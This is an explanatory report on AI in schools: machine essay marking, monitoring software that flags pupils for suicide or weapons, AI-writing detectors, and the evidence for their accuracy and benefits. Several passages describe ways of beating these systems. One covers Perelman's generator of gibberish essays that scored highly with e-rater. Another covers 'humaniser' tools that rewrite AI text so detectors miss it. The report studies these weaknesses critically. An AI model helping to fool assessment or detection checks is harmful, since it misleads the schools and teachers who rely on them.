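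The low-confidence essays were also hard for people to mark, so sending them to a person gives a less certain result. Two human markers gave the same mark on these essays about 12 percentage points less often than on the random sample.

Other states divide the marking between people and machines differently. The Ohio Department of Education (2026) has people check the first 500 answers and then a quarter of the rest. In New Jersey, from about 2016, one person and one engine marked every essay, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's tests at the time, told Government Technology that the department later moved away from having both mark each essay.

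### The case for machine marking

Supporters of machine marking start from the weaknesses of human marking. In the Texas random sample, two trained markers using the same rubric gave an essay the same mark for ideas or conventions between 60 and 74 per cent of the time, depending on the grade level and the trait, even though they had only three or four marks to choose from.

West Virginia officials used a comparison of this kind to win over sceptical teachers. Sandra Foster, who coordinated the state's tests, told Education Week (2014) that a trained teacher and the engine together had done better than two trained teachers. Attali and Burstein looked at almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays on different questions. The correlation between a pupil's two marks was 0.59 when e-rater gave them and 0.58 when each was the average of two human marks, so the software alone was about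 as consistent as two people. Consistency is weak evidence of good marking, though, since an engine that marked only on length might also be consistent.

Human markers also tire and may be harsher on the two-hundredth essay than on the first. A feature-counting engine or a fixed neural network gives the same essay the same mark every time, although a large language model may not.

Teachers can also be biased by what they know about the pupil. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020), David Quinn had teachers mark the same piece of writing by a second-grader, with a name that suggested either a Black or a white child. Teachers rated the work lower under the Black child's name when they judged whether it was at grade level, but Quinn found no such gap when they used a rubric with specific criteria. An engine that never receives the name cannot be biased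 by it. But Quinn's finding suggests that a good rubric can remove much of this bias without any software, and an engine can still reproduce other prejudices in the human marks it was trained on.

The strongest practical argument for machine marking is that it lets states ask pupils to write. Jose Rios, director of student assessment at the Texas Education Agency, told The Texas Tribune that the agency wanted to keep as many of the redesigned test's written questions as it could, but that they "take an incredible amount of time to score". Without machine marking, a large state may realistically have to use more multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of writing. Cambium also says that results come back faster.

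The Texas agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year, but a representative later told The Austin Chronicle that the net saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million. The representative also said that the number of human markers fell by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, which conflicts with the figure of 6,000 markers that the agency had earlier given The Texas Tribune for 2023. A teacher in Austin who dislikes the engine still told the Chronicle that she would probably rather the state spent the money on classrooms than on "paying people to read the test".

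### The case against machine marking

Critics of feature-counting engines say that they reward signs of good writing, such as long words, instead of the quality of the writing. Page's method works as long as pupils who write well also use longer words. Once pupils know what the engine measures, they can use long words without writing well.

In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish. It took them four weeks, meeting once a week. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the essays got high marks from all four scoring engines the group could access. Pearson refused access to its engine because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

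The fullest test used a website where people pay to practise for the GRE, the admission exam for American graduate schools. Perelman submitted 38 generated essays, and e-rater gave 16 of them the top mark of 6. One of the 16 included the line "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Length mattered a great deal. Perelman had combined pairs of essays to make them longer, and 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. When Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine marking, ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early engines, the 271-word speech got only 2s and 3s.

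ETS responded by developing a filter for the generated essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, showed that software could flag these essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith, but warned that they were only one way of gaming a scoring engine. Perelman replied that the filter addressed a problem that doesn't arise in practice, since no pupil can run the generator in an exam hall. Coaches can still teach pupils to pad their essays and memorise rare words. Perelman added that, on ETS's own figures, the updated e-rater still gave most of the gibberish in one set of 20,000 essays a 5 out of 6, even though the filter flagged it.

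These results come from older engines that counted features. In a neural network, the words around "scrofulous" affect the score, so plain gibberish probably does worse today. The Texas engine also has a cruder defence, its code for unfamiliar words. Human markers gave zero to at least 97 per cent of the answers this code flagged, and few schoolchildren's essays would contain words like Perelman's.

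Recent studies of large language models mostly compare their marks with human ones, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which the models' marks were reliable across thousands of essays of several kinds. They also cite work from 2022 and 2025 that found bias, or failures when researchers tried to mislead the software, and a 2026 study that found systematic disagreement with human marking. A fluent essay with an empty argument would be a harder test for these models than gibberish, and closer to what a coached pupil would write.

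Some critics also worry that engines cannot recognise originality. Kevin Brown, a former superintendent who leads the Texas Association of School Administrators, said that human markers had rewarded pupils for "having their own voice". Rozunick replied that the Texas system is designed not to penalise unusual answers. Page faced the same objection in the 1960s. He had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and found that his 30 features predicted the creativity ratings about as well as the mechanics ratings. The teachers agreed with one another least on creativity.

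Page took this as a success, but counts of commas and word lengths cannot contain much information about creativity. The teachers may have given high marks on every trait to pupils who wrote well in general, a habit known as the halo effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that their language models' failure to separate the rubric's categories may reflect the same habit. An engine that reproduces this habit will match the teachers' creativity marks without measuring originality.

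Schools may also start to teach pupils to write for the scoring engine. San Antonio's school district feared that teachers would be pressured to teach formulaic writing, and Brownsville has added automated scoring tools to its test preparation. Sarah Walker, the Austin teacher, thinks she has used AI to mark a practice essay so that her pupils could see the kind of feedback their "evaluator" would give. Teachers are adjusting to the engine, but nobody has measured whether their pupils write worse. Tony Perez, who supports English teachers in another San Antonio district, told them that good writing instruction would still serve pupils well.

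Teachers were also coaching students to write to a formula before states used scoring engines. Perelman cites a 1983 account of human markers at Brooklyn College who found a batch of papers that all used the same linking words in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The markers recognised the coaching, but Perelman argues that an engine would have rewarded it.

Writing scores in West Virginia rose after the state introduced its essay-marking engine, which might mean that pupils wrote better or that they had learned what the engine scores highly.

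Teachers' unions and superintendents object to both the marks and the secrecy around the engine. *STAAR Test Scores Are Low as We All Knew They Would Be*, by the teachers' union Texas AFT, pointed out that about 8 in 10 written answers on one high school English test got zero in autumn 2023, when the engine was in use, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when only people marked them. The state replied that most pupils who sit the autumn test are retaking it after a low score. That explains much of the rise, but the Lewisville district, where some pupils take the test for the first time in December, also reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. Its superintendent, Lori Rapp, could not tell whether the engine or the question caused it, and said the state had not shown districts enough of how the engine worked. The marks matter to districts because Texas can replace an elected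 school board after poor results.

### Letting software advise and teachers decide

A middle position is that software may advise but a teacher must decide. This fits the classroom best, because a teacher who is going to read the essays anyway can use the software's mark as a second opinion, overrule it, and explain the decision to the pupil. The teacher may also know things the software has no access to, such as how the child wrote in September.

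On a state test, the marker is not a teacher who knows the pupil, so the principle has to take another form. In the strictest form, which New Jersey once used, a person and an engine both mark every essay. ETS has used e-rater in the same way on the admission test for business schools. This keeps a person responsible for every mark, but the state must again pay someone to read every essay, so it loses most of the saving.

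Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants trained educators to do the marking, but if software does it, he wants a person to check the work of any pupil who fails. Checking only failing pupils' work would cost much less than having people mark everything, and would direct human attention to the errors that do pupils most harm. But it wouldn't catch pupils the software had wrongly passed, who might miss out on extra teaching. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consultancy, is comfortable with software marking about 80 per cent of the writing as long as people back it up, which would leave people deciding only the marks that reach them.

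## How often alerts and accusations are wrong

Texas can check its scoring engine against a random sample of essays that people have marked, but schools have no similar check on safety alerts or accusations of cheating. The evidence about those errors comes from arithmetic, a handful of public records and, for AI-writing detectors, tests on texts whose origin is known.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

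Suppose 20 pupils in a district of 10,000 are at acute risk of suicide, and the district's software has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,980 pupils, or about 100. Only 16 of the roughly 116 alerts are right, a precision of about 14 per cent. The table shows how the results change with the number of pupils at risk and the alert threshold, still for a district of 10,000.

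| Pupils at acute risk | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Pupils missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 100 | 4 | 14% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 20 | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 1 | 4% |
| 20 (lower threshold) | 95% | 5% | 19 | 499 | 1 | 4% |
| 20 (higher threshold) | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At the higher threshold, half the alerts are correct, but the software misses 10 of the 20 pupils. To catch 16 of the 20 and still have half its alerts correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 620 harmless pupils.

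Software with a precision of 14 per cent can still be useful, depending on how schools respond to its alerts. If a counsellor talks informally with 116 flagged pupils and finds 16 in danger, the conversations were probably worthwhile. Sending a police officer to all 116 homes would be much harder to defend.

False alerts also add up because monitoring is continuous. If the software wrongly flagged a random 1 per cent of harmless pupils each month, it would flag almost 10 per cent of them at least once in ten months. In practice some pupils probably trigger it repeatedly, so the share would be smaller.

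### What school records show

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, according to Lurye's analysis of the district's records for the Associated Press. That gives a precision of a little over a third, compared with 14 per cent for the invented district, but it counts an alert as right if officials saw any kind of issue. Officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even 100 such threats, all within those ten months, would be only about a twelfth of the alerts. Officials dismissed most of the alerts even though Gaggle's own reviewers had let them through.

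Lawrence's older keyword-matching software did worse. In December 2023 the district said that it had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false because the software could not take context into account (Lawrence Journal-World, *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*). False alerts from Gaggle were rarer but still a problem, and some came from pupils describing their struggles in college essays. The district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software*), so the district's error count describes a product it no longer uses.

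There is no published count of how many of Gaggle's alerts in Vancouver, Washington, were false. The Hechinger Report found that the alerts concerned about 10 per cent of the district's pupils in a year, and about one in four at the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics. Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for concerns about suicide and almost 800 for violent threats. The false alarms included an essay about the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends. The arts school's rate might be high because its pupils presumably write more stories and poems than most, but nobody seems to have checked.

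Polk County in Florida has more than 100,000 pupils, and its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, Lurye reports. That is about one alert a year for every 800 pupils, while in Vancouver the software flagged one pupil in ten. Differences in how troubled the children are surely don't explain all of this 80-fold gap. Polk County's figure may count only alerts that reached safety officers, and the two districts may use different settings, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of children in danger.

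Such records can give precision at best, since they leave out the children the software missed. To estimate sensitivity, a district would have to find the children in danger another way. It could give every pupil a confidential questionnaire, or look back at pupils who needed treatment for self-harm and check whether the software had flagged them. The Owasso district in Oklahoma received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 281 of them for suicide, and told reporters it did not track how well the technology worked.

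Even precision depends on who decides which alerts were real. In August 2023 Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee for joking in a school chat about killing Mexicans, after friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". Police arrested her and a court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, so anyone judging alerts by their outcomes would count this one as true. Her mother called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed that it was no threat. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, wished the school had made it "a teachable moment". In Vancouver, school officials say alerts are warranted even when they turn out to be false alarms. An official with that view would probably record few alerts as nonissues, while a pupil summoned by the principal over a short story might well record one.

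The people who judge the alerts work for the district that bought the software. In MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, a requester asked the Lawrence, Kansas, school district for records about checking Gaggle's efficacy or bias. The district replied that it had no records about validating the software for bias, and added that Gaggle had helped it find children in crisis.

### The web pages that GoGuardian flagged

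Maass, Barnett and Kelley (2023), in *GoGuardian*, a report for EFF, could examine the flagged pages directly instead of relying on officials' verdicts. They used a database of government purchases to find districts with GoGuardian contracts and sent public records requests to 27 of them. They chose districts of different sizes and regions, and set out to compare states that restrict material on race and LGBTQ people, such as Florida and Texas, with California. Eight districts supplied data and two agencies sent partial records. GoGuardian then told the researchers that it had revised its keyword list in late 2022, so they asked the eight districts again, and three sent complete files.

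One of the three, Imperial in southern California, has about 4,400 pupils. GoGuardian flagged 9,387 of their website visits in six days of March 2023, about two per pupil. More than 1,000 of these were searches for video games that the school's filter would not block. Another 68 were visits to the district's own online learning platform, and 44 were to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. A little over 100 searches concerned drugs, and the only direct reference to suicide was the title of a rap song.

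Many of the errors came from the keyword list. At Lake Travis in Texas, GoGuardian flagged more than 900 visits for the word "colon", including visits to pages about punctuation and about Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Cristóbal Colón. The software also scans a page's code, which the pupil cannot see. It flagged a National Archives page showing the US Constitution because the code contained the titles of two other works, one with the word "bloody" and one with "Nazi".

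GoGuardian has a more selective feature, Smart Alerts, which flags a page when an algorithm is at least 50 per cent confident that it is explicit. If that confidence were a well-calibrated probability, at least half of the alerts would be right. Alvord, another Texas district, supplied dozens of these alerts, and the researchers judged only two of the flagged pages to be explicit. The others included an online calculator and advice on how to stop thumb-sucking. The feature also correctly flagged a few pupils who were reading about suicide.

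GoGuardian concedes on its support pages that its keyword flags can create "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise". The company told Maass and colleagues that its revised list held only terms linked to schools' legal duty to keep out explicit and harmful content, but they found that the great majority of the keywords had not changed. They also criticised GoGuardian for telling US senators that about 90 per cent of its 44 million alerts in 2020 were for explicit or inappropriate content. That figure is the share the software labelled explicit or inappropriate, and the share that actually was may be far lower.

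These flags are more like entries in a web filter's log than suicide alerts, and a false one probably does less harm. A school might not count some of the harmless flags as mistakes, since a principal may want to know that pupils are getting round the filter to play games. The sample is also small and consists of districts that chose to answer, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns against the software. EFF suspects that Beacon, GoGuardian's suicide-alert product, may not be much more accurate, but its researchers had only a small selection of Beacon alerts.

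### Weapon detectors

Guns at school entrances are even rarer. In November, TechSpot reported in *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) that Hempfield Area High School had switched off an AI weapon detector that kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The system, made by CurvePoint, uses sensors near the entrances instead of cameras. The sensors measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns associated with weapons. Hempfield was part of a pilot that Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, expected to cover 15 districts.

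The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. Even 95 per cent might not have helped much. If it meant wrongly flagging 5 per cent of unarmed people, a school of 2,000 pupils would have 100 false alarms every morning, and on almost every morning there would be no real one. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a test site and that the company does not yet support everyday use.

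At Kenwood High School in Maryland, an AI camera system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun, and police handcuffed a 16-year-old. AI detection has found real guns elsewhere, including six in one district, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press.

### How an AI-writing detector scores an essay

Most detectors of AI writing work from the finished text alone. One signal they use is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the essay and estimates the probability of each word, given the words before it. Then

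perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the words' probabilities),

where the geometric mean is an average based on multiplying the numbers instead of adding them. If the model gives every word a probability of one half, perplexity is 2. If it gives every word a probability of one in 20, perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so low perplexity points to a chatbot, but a pupil who writes plain, conventional sentences will also score low.

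According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, GPTZero relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and on "burstiness", how much that surprise varies through the text. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai instead train classifiers on human and AI writing to find the differences. Hao (2026), a researcher at ETS, warns in the chapter *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that asking a chatbot whether an essay is AI-written is highly unreliable. Hao finds detection easier in supervised exams, where everyone answers the same known questions, than in open settings, which would include homework.

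Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, also checks for AI writing in prose of at least 300 words, a minimum that presumably rules out much of what younger pupils write. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels those above a threshold as AI. Teachers see the percentage of sentences labelled this way. A figure of 98 per cent means that the software labelled nearly every sentence as AI, not that there is a 98 per cent chance that the pupil cheated. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, notes that a teacher could read such a number in several ways, including as the probability that the pupil used AI at some point.

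### How many honest pupils a detector flags

Turnitin says that its false positive rate is under 1 per cent for documents that it scores as more than 20 per cent AI-written. Before each update, it tests the software on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. Since 2023 it has shown no figure for scores from 1 to 19 per cent because it found more false positives in that range, K-12 Dive reported. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, a post by Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, gives a higher error rate of about 4 per cent for single sentences. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay written without AI would have two sentences labelled as AI on average.

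Outside researchers have run similar tests on other detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays sent to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was available. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used abstracts of academic papers. Epoch AI used passages by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The table gives the share of human texts that each detector labelled as AI-written.

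| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

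Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, also found false positive rates below 1 per cent for all three products, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Detectors did much worse in a 2023 test described in *Who Wrote This?*, in which seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by second-language writers.

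Even so, a school's own rate may be higher. None of these tests covered Turnitin, and none used schoolchildren's writing. A detector with no false positives in a sample of 495 could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The rate can also vary greatly by genre. Fiction made up a third of the sample but accounted for 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, so its rate on fiction was about 10 per cent.

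Free detectors can be far worse than any of these. Jabarian and Imas found that open-source ones misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text, according to a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025). *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on writing in Kazakh. One flagged a third of the human-written student reports and essays, and another flagged almost 80 per cent of the essays.

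The way a teacher reads the result can also raise the error rate. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", meaning partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as well as "AI" labels as flags, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6 and 12 per cent of applicants on at least one of their five essays, depending on the year. When they counted only "AI" labels, the figure was no more than 0.5 per cent. With both labels counted, the share of applicants wrongly flagged was more than four times the share of essays wrongly flagged, so the errors mostly fell on different people.

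Suppose a school runs every essay through a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Its 1,000 pupils each hand in 20 essays a year, and a chatbot wrote one essay in five. The detector correctly flags 3,600 of the 4,000 AI essays and wrongly flags 160 of the 16,000 honest ones. Precision is 96 per cent, so a teacher who believes a flag will nearly always be right, yet the school could still accuse honest pupils 160 times a year. If errors fell at random, a pupil who wrote all 20 essays without help would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag. At the rates in the table, the school would make between 16 and 48 false accusations a year with GPTZero, based on the admissions essays, and about three with Pangram, based on the 5,000 abstracts.

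Mount Royal University's *Advisory*, from Canada, uses the same kind of calculation to argue against trusting detectors. It cites work by Bassett and colleagues showing that, with these two error rates, a flag may be right less than half the time or more than 95 per cent of the time, depending on how many students use AI, which the university cannot measure. That is correct, but flags are right less than half the time only if chatbots wrote about 1 per cent of the essays or less, and more than 95 per cent of the time once chatbots wrote about 17 per cent. GPTZero labelled 29 per cent of the 2025 admissions essays as AI, so the higher figure is probably nearer the truth, at least for adult applicants.

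By May 2023, a few weeks after its launch, Turnitin's AI-writing detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and scored 9.6 per cent of them, about 3.7 million, as more than 20 per cent AI-written. If its false positive rate was 1 per cent, at most 385,000 of those 3.7 million scores were wrong, or about one in ten.

### What the makers' caution costs

Makers of AI detectors keep false accusations rare by letting more AI writing through. Turnitin says it is "comfortable" with missing some AI text for this reason, and that a document it scores at 50 per cent could be as much as 65 per cent AI. It tells teachers not to use the score as the only basis for action. Chechitelli, in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, advises them to "assume positive intent" when the evidence is unclear.

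How much AI text the detectors miss depends on how the pupil used the chatbot. When Epoch AI asked language models for something simple, such as a short story about a lost dog, the three detectors caught almost everything. When it showed the models five passages by an author and asked for the same style, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent. In the test on 5,000 human abstracts, Pangram wrongly flagged only one, but it missed between 26.5 and 45.2 per cent of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the subject. Pupils can also run an essay through a "humaniser", software that rewrites AI text to evade detection. When Karr and colleagues ran AI texts through one such product, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96 per cent of them.

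The same researchers also asked a language model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, as a pupil might with a finished essay. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. The instruction allowed more than grammar corrections, and the flags would be correct at a school that bans all AI help. But where a school allows polishing, a pupil who wrote the essay and had a chatbot polish it is more likely to be accused than one who had a chatbot write it and then used a humaniser.

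A school may not be able to fix this by changing the detector's threshold. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged only from 85 to 80 per cent, and the share of recent originals only from 15.8 to 14.9 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the flagged originals were false positives, because their authors may have used AI. Teachers usually have the same problem with flagged essays.

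Detectors also need regular retraining because new language models write differently, so an error rate measured on one version of a detector and one set of models can soon be out of date. The newest models that Turnitin lists as detectable came out in March 2026. The list omits GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which Epoch AI used in its test, though Turnitin may still detect their writing.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what rate of false accusations it will tolerate, such as 0.5 per cent of human writing, and compare detectors at that rate. A school could also measure a detector's rate of false accusations on its own pupils' work. It would need only a few hundred essays that it knows were written without AI, either from before November 2022 or handwritten in class and then typed up.

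## Whether monitoring protects pupils or silences them

A correct alert protects a child only if an adult responds and the response helps. Opponents of monitoring also argue that children stop writing and searching freely when they know somebody is reading. If that is true, monitoring protects pupils less, because those who stop writing about their problems on school accounts stop setting off alerts.

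### Suicide rates in counties with GoGuardian's software

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, seems to be the only study of whether monitoring is linked to fewer deaths. It compared youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's suicide-alert product, with those in 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 per cent lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographic and regional differences.

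Their method is called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison of the Beacon counties would credit the software with everything else that changed in those years. Comparing the two groups only at the end would credit it with any gap that already existed. The method instead subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect = (change in the Beacon counties) − (change in the other counties).

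In an invented example, both groups start at 10 suicides a year per 100,000 young people. The rate falls to 9 in the Beacon counties and rises to 12 in the others. The estimated effect is the change in the Beacon counties minus the change in the others, or −1 − 2 = −3. The Beacon counties end up 25 per cent below the others, though their own rate fell by only 10 per cent. The estimate is right only if the rate in the Beacon counties would also have risen to 12 without the software. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' rates followed similar trends before the software was introduced.

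GoGuardian (2019) announced Beacon in February 2019, so 2018 is the only full year in the data before its general release. That is too short a period to check well whether counties were following similar trends, because counties with similar rates over a year or two may still be heading in different directions.

GoGuardian also appears to have been involved in the study. A footnote to the company's post about the findings (GoGuardian, 2025) begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data". The result could still be right, but GoGuardian sells the product and so has an interest in which counties and years the analysis includes. The researchers wrote that "causal inferences are limited", and the company repeated that caution in its May 2025 post. By September, GoGuardian was citing the 26 per cent figure in a press release as part of Beacon's "proven track record".

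Youth suicide is also rare enough for chance to change a county's rate a lot. In a county with 2,000 young people, one death moves the rate from zero to 50 per 100,000. Pooling 65 counties helps, but how much depends on their size. If the usual rate is 10 per 100,000 a year and the average Beacon county has 20,000 young people, the group would normally have about 260 deaths in two years. A 26.4 per cent shortfall would then be 69 deaths, far too many to attribute to chance. If the average is 5,000, the group would normally have about 65 deaths, and chance alone would produce a shortfall of 17 or more about one time in 50. Suicides also tend to cluster, so the real swings are probably wider than this calculation allows.

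The study measured deaths across whole counties, but a district buys software only for its own pupils. A county can contain several districts, as well as private schools and young people who have left school. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and did nothing for the rest, a 26.4 per cent reduction across the county would require schools to find and save about 53 per cent of the covered pupils who would otherwise have died.

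That would be an extraordinary result for suicide prevention. Between the opening of the national 988 crisis line in July 2022 and the end of 2024, youth suicides were 11 per cent below the projected number, according to the health-care journal AJMC (2026). *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training requirements*, by Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues, found no link between state rules requiring school staff to train in suicide prevention and changes in youth suicide rates.

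The districts in the Beacon group had also chosen to use it. A district that pays for suicide alerts has probably also trained staff, hired counsellors or talked to parents about suicide, and adjusting for demographics would not remove the effect of those efforts. The requirement that use be "sustained" may matter too, because a county could fall out of the group if its district dropped Beacon after a pupil's death. But GoGuardian announced in January 2020 that every customer of its Admin product could have Beacon free, so some of the comparison counties may have used it for a while, which would make any benefit look smaller.

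The pandemic complicates the comparison further. Schaller and fellow economists found that youth suicides fell 25 per cent in March 2020, when American schools closed, and stayed low through the summer. That fall was about as large as the gap credited to Beacon. In earlier years, suicides had also dropped in the summer holidays and risen again when school started, sooner in counties where term began in August. If the Beacon counties kept pupils at home for longer than the others in 2021, perhaps because they had more laptops to teach with, the difference-in-differences estimate of the software's effect would include the effect of remote schooling.

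Other researchers have dealt with some of these problems. A team evaluating the Garrett Lee Smith programme, which trains teachers, doctors and others to spot young people at risk, matched 466 counties that had the training with 1,161 that had been similar beforehand, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The team that studied the 988 line recalculated the expected deaths without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected, Scientific American reported. For Beacon, researchers could test whether suicides fell furthest where the software covered the largest share of pupils. They could also look at adults aged 25 to 34 in the same counties. If suicides in that group fell just as much, software on school accounts was not the cause.

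### Whether earlier alerts predict worse ones

The other large study of monitoring data, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), examined whether warning signs build up before a pupil writes something alarming. It did not look at deaths. The team came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and from Bark, a company that gives schools free monitoring software. The data covered school accounts and devices from July 2019 to May 2020.

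The researchers identified 227 pupils for whom Bark had raised a severe alert, which meant that human reviewers had confirmed a statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. They matched each one with five pupils at the same school who had joined the system on the same day and sent a similar amount of email. They then compared what Bark had flagged in the two groups before the severe alert, in eight categories such as cyberbullying, violence, depression and profanity. Content flagged as cyberbullying made up 1.97 per cent of online activity among pupils with severe alerts and 0.96 per cent in the comparison group. When the researchers put all eight categories into one model, only depression, profanity and sexual content were still clearly linked to severe alerts.

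The number of categories mattered most. Pupils flagged in five or more had about 79 times the odds of a later severe alert as pupils flagged in none, with a margin of error from 34 to 180. But the risk being multiplied is very small. If one in 20,000 pupils with no earlier flags later had a severe alert, about one in 250 pupils flagged in five or more categories would. A school that treated flags in five categories as a sign of imminent danger would be wrong about nearly all of those pupils.

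The mild alerts and the severe one also both came from Bark's software. Sumner and colleagues had no hospital records, so they could not tell which pupils harmed themselves. A pupil who writes about her feelings in school email is more likely to set off both kinds of alert than an equally unhappy pupil who writes about homework. Matching pupils on email volume allows for how much they write, but not for how candid they are. A pupil who attempted suicide without typing anything about it at school could even have ended up in the comparison group.

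Bark's service covered more than 5 million children. If the researchers searched all their accounts, they found one severe case in about 22,000 pupils over ten months. In a national survey in 2019, 18.8 per cent of high school pupils said that they had seriously considered attempting suicide. Considering suicide is much more common than attempting it, and Bark's pupils included younger children, but the gap is still very large. Either the study drew on a small part of Bark's customers or most pupils in danger never mentioned it on a school account.

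Sumner and colleagues make a reasonable case for continuing this kind of research. Schools that screen for suicide risk with questionnaires depend on what pupils disclose, and pupils under-report suicidal thoughts. But the study was not designed to test whether alerts led to help, or whether the help worked.

### What reviewers of the evidence have concluded

The RAND researchers called their work on suicide monitoring a "preliminary examination" and found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as The Hechinger Report noted, so their finding does not show that the software fails. Jessica Welburn Paige, a lead researcher, said in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024) that, for these monitoring tools, there was "limited systematic evidence that they work". The RAND team wrote in TIME that nobody had documented whether flagged pupils went on to get medical or mental health care, or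 to have a violent encounter with the police.

Others have reached the same view. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum called the systems "unproven" (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*). In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics called the technology promising but said there was too little data to judge how well it identifies pupils at risk. The Beacon preprint came out after all these judgements but is too weak to overturn them.

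### Rescues, examinations and other counts

Without better studies, companies and districts offer counts. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) notes that companies base their claims of thousands of lives saved on their own alert data. GoGuardian, for example, says Beacon kept 18,623 pupils from physical harm. According to a footnote in the company's press release, that is the number of at-risk pupils Beacon alerted schools to between March 2020 and July 2024. The claim therefore assumes that every alert was right, that every pupil would otherwise have come to harm, and that none did afterwards.

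The school district of Neosho, Missouri, offers a more persuasive case for monitoring. The Pitch reported that Tracy Clements, its director of counselling, had no interest in Beacon when the company offered her a trial. Within weeks, Beacon alerted her that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Neosho averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, and had none in the four years after.

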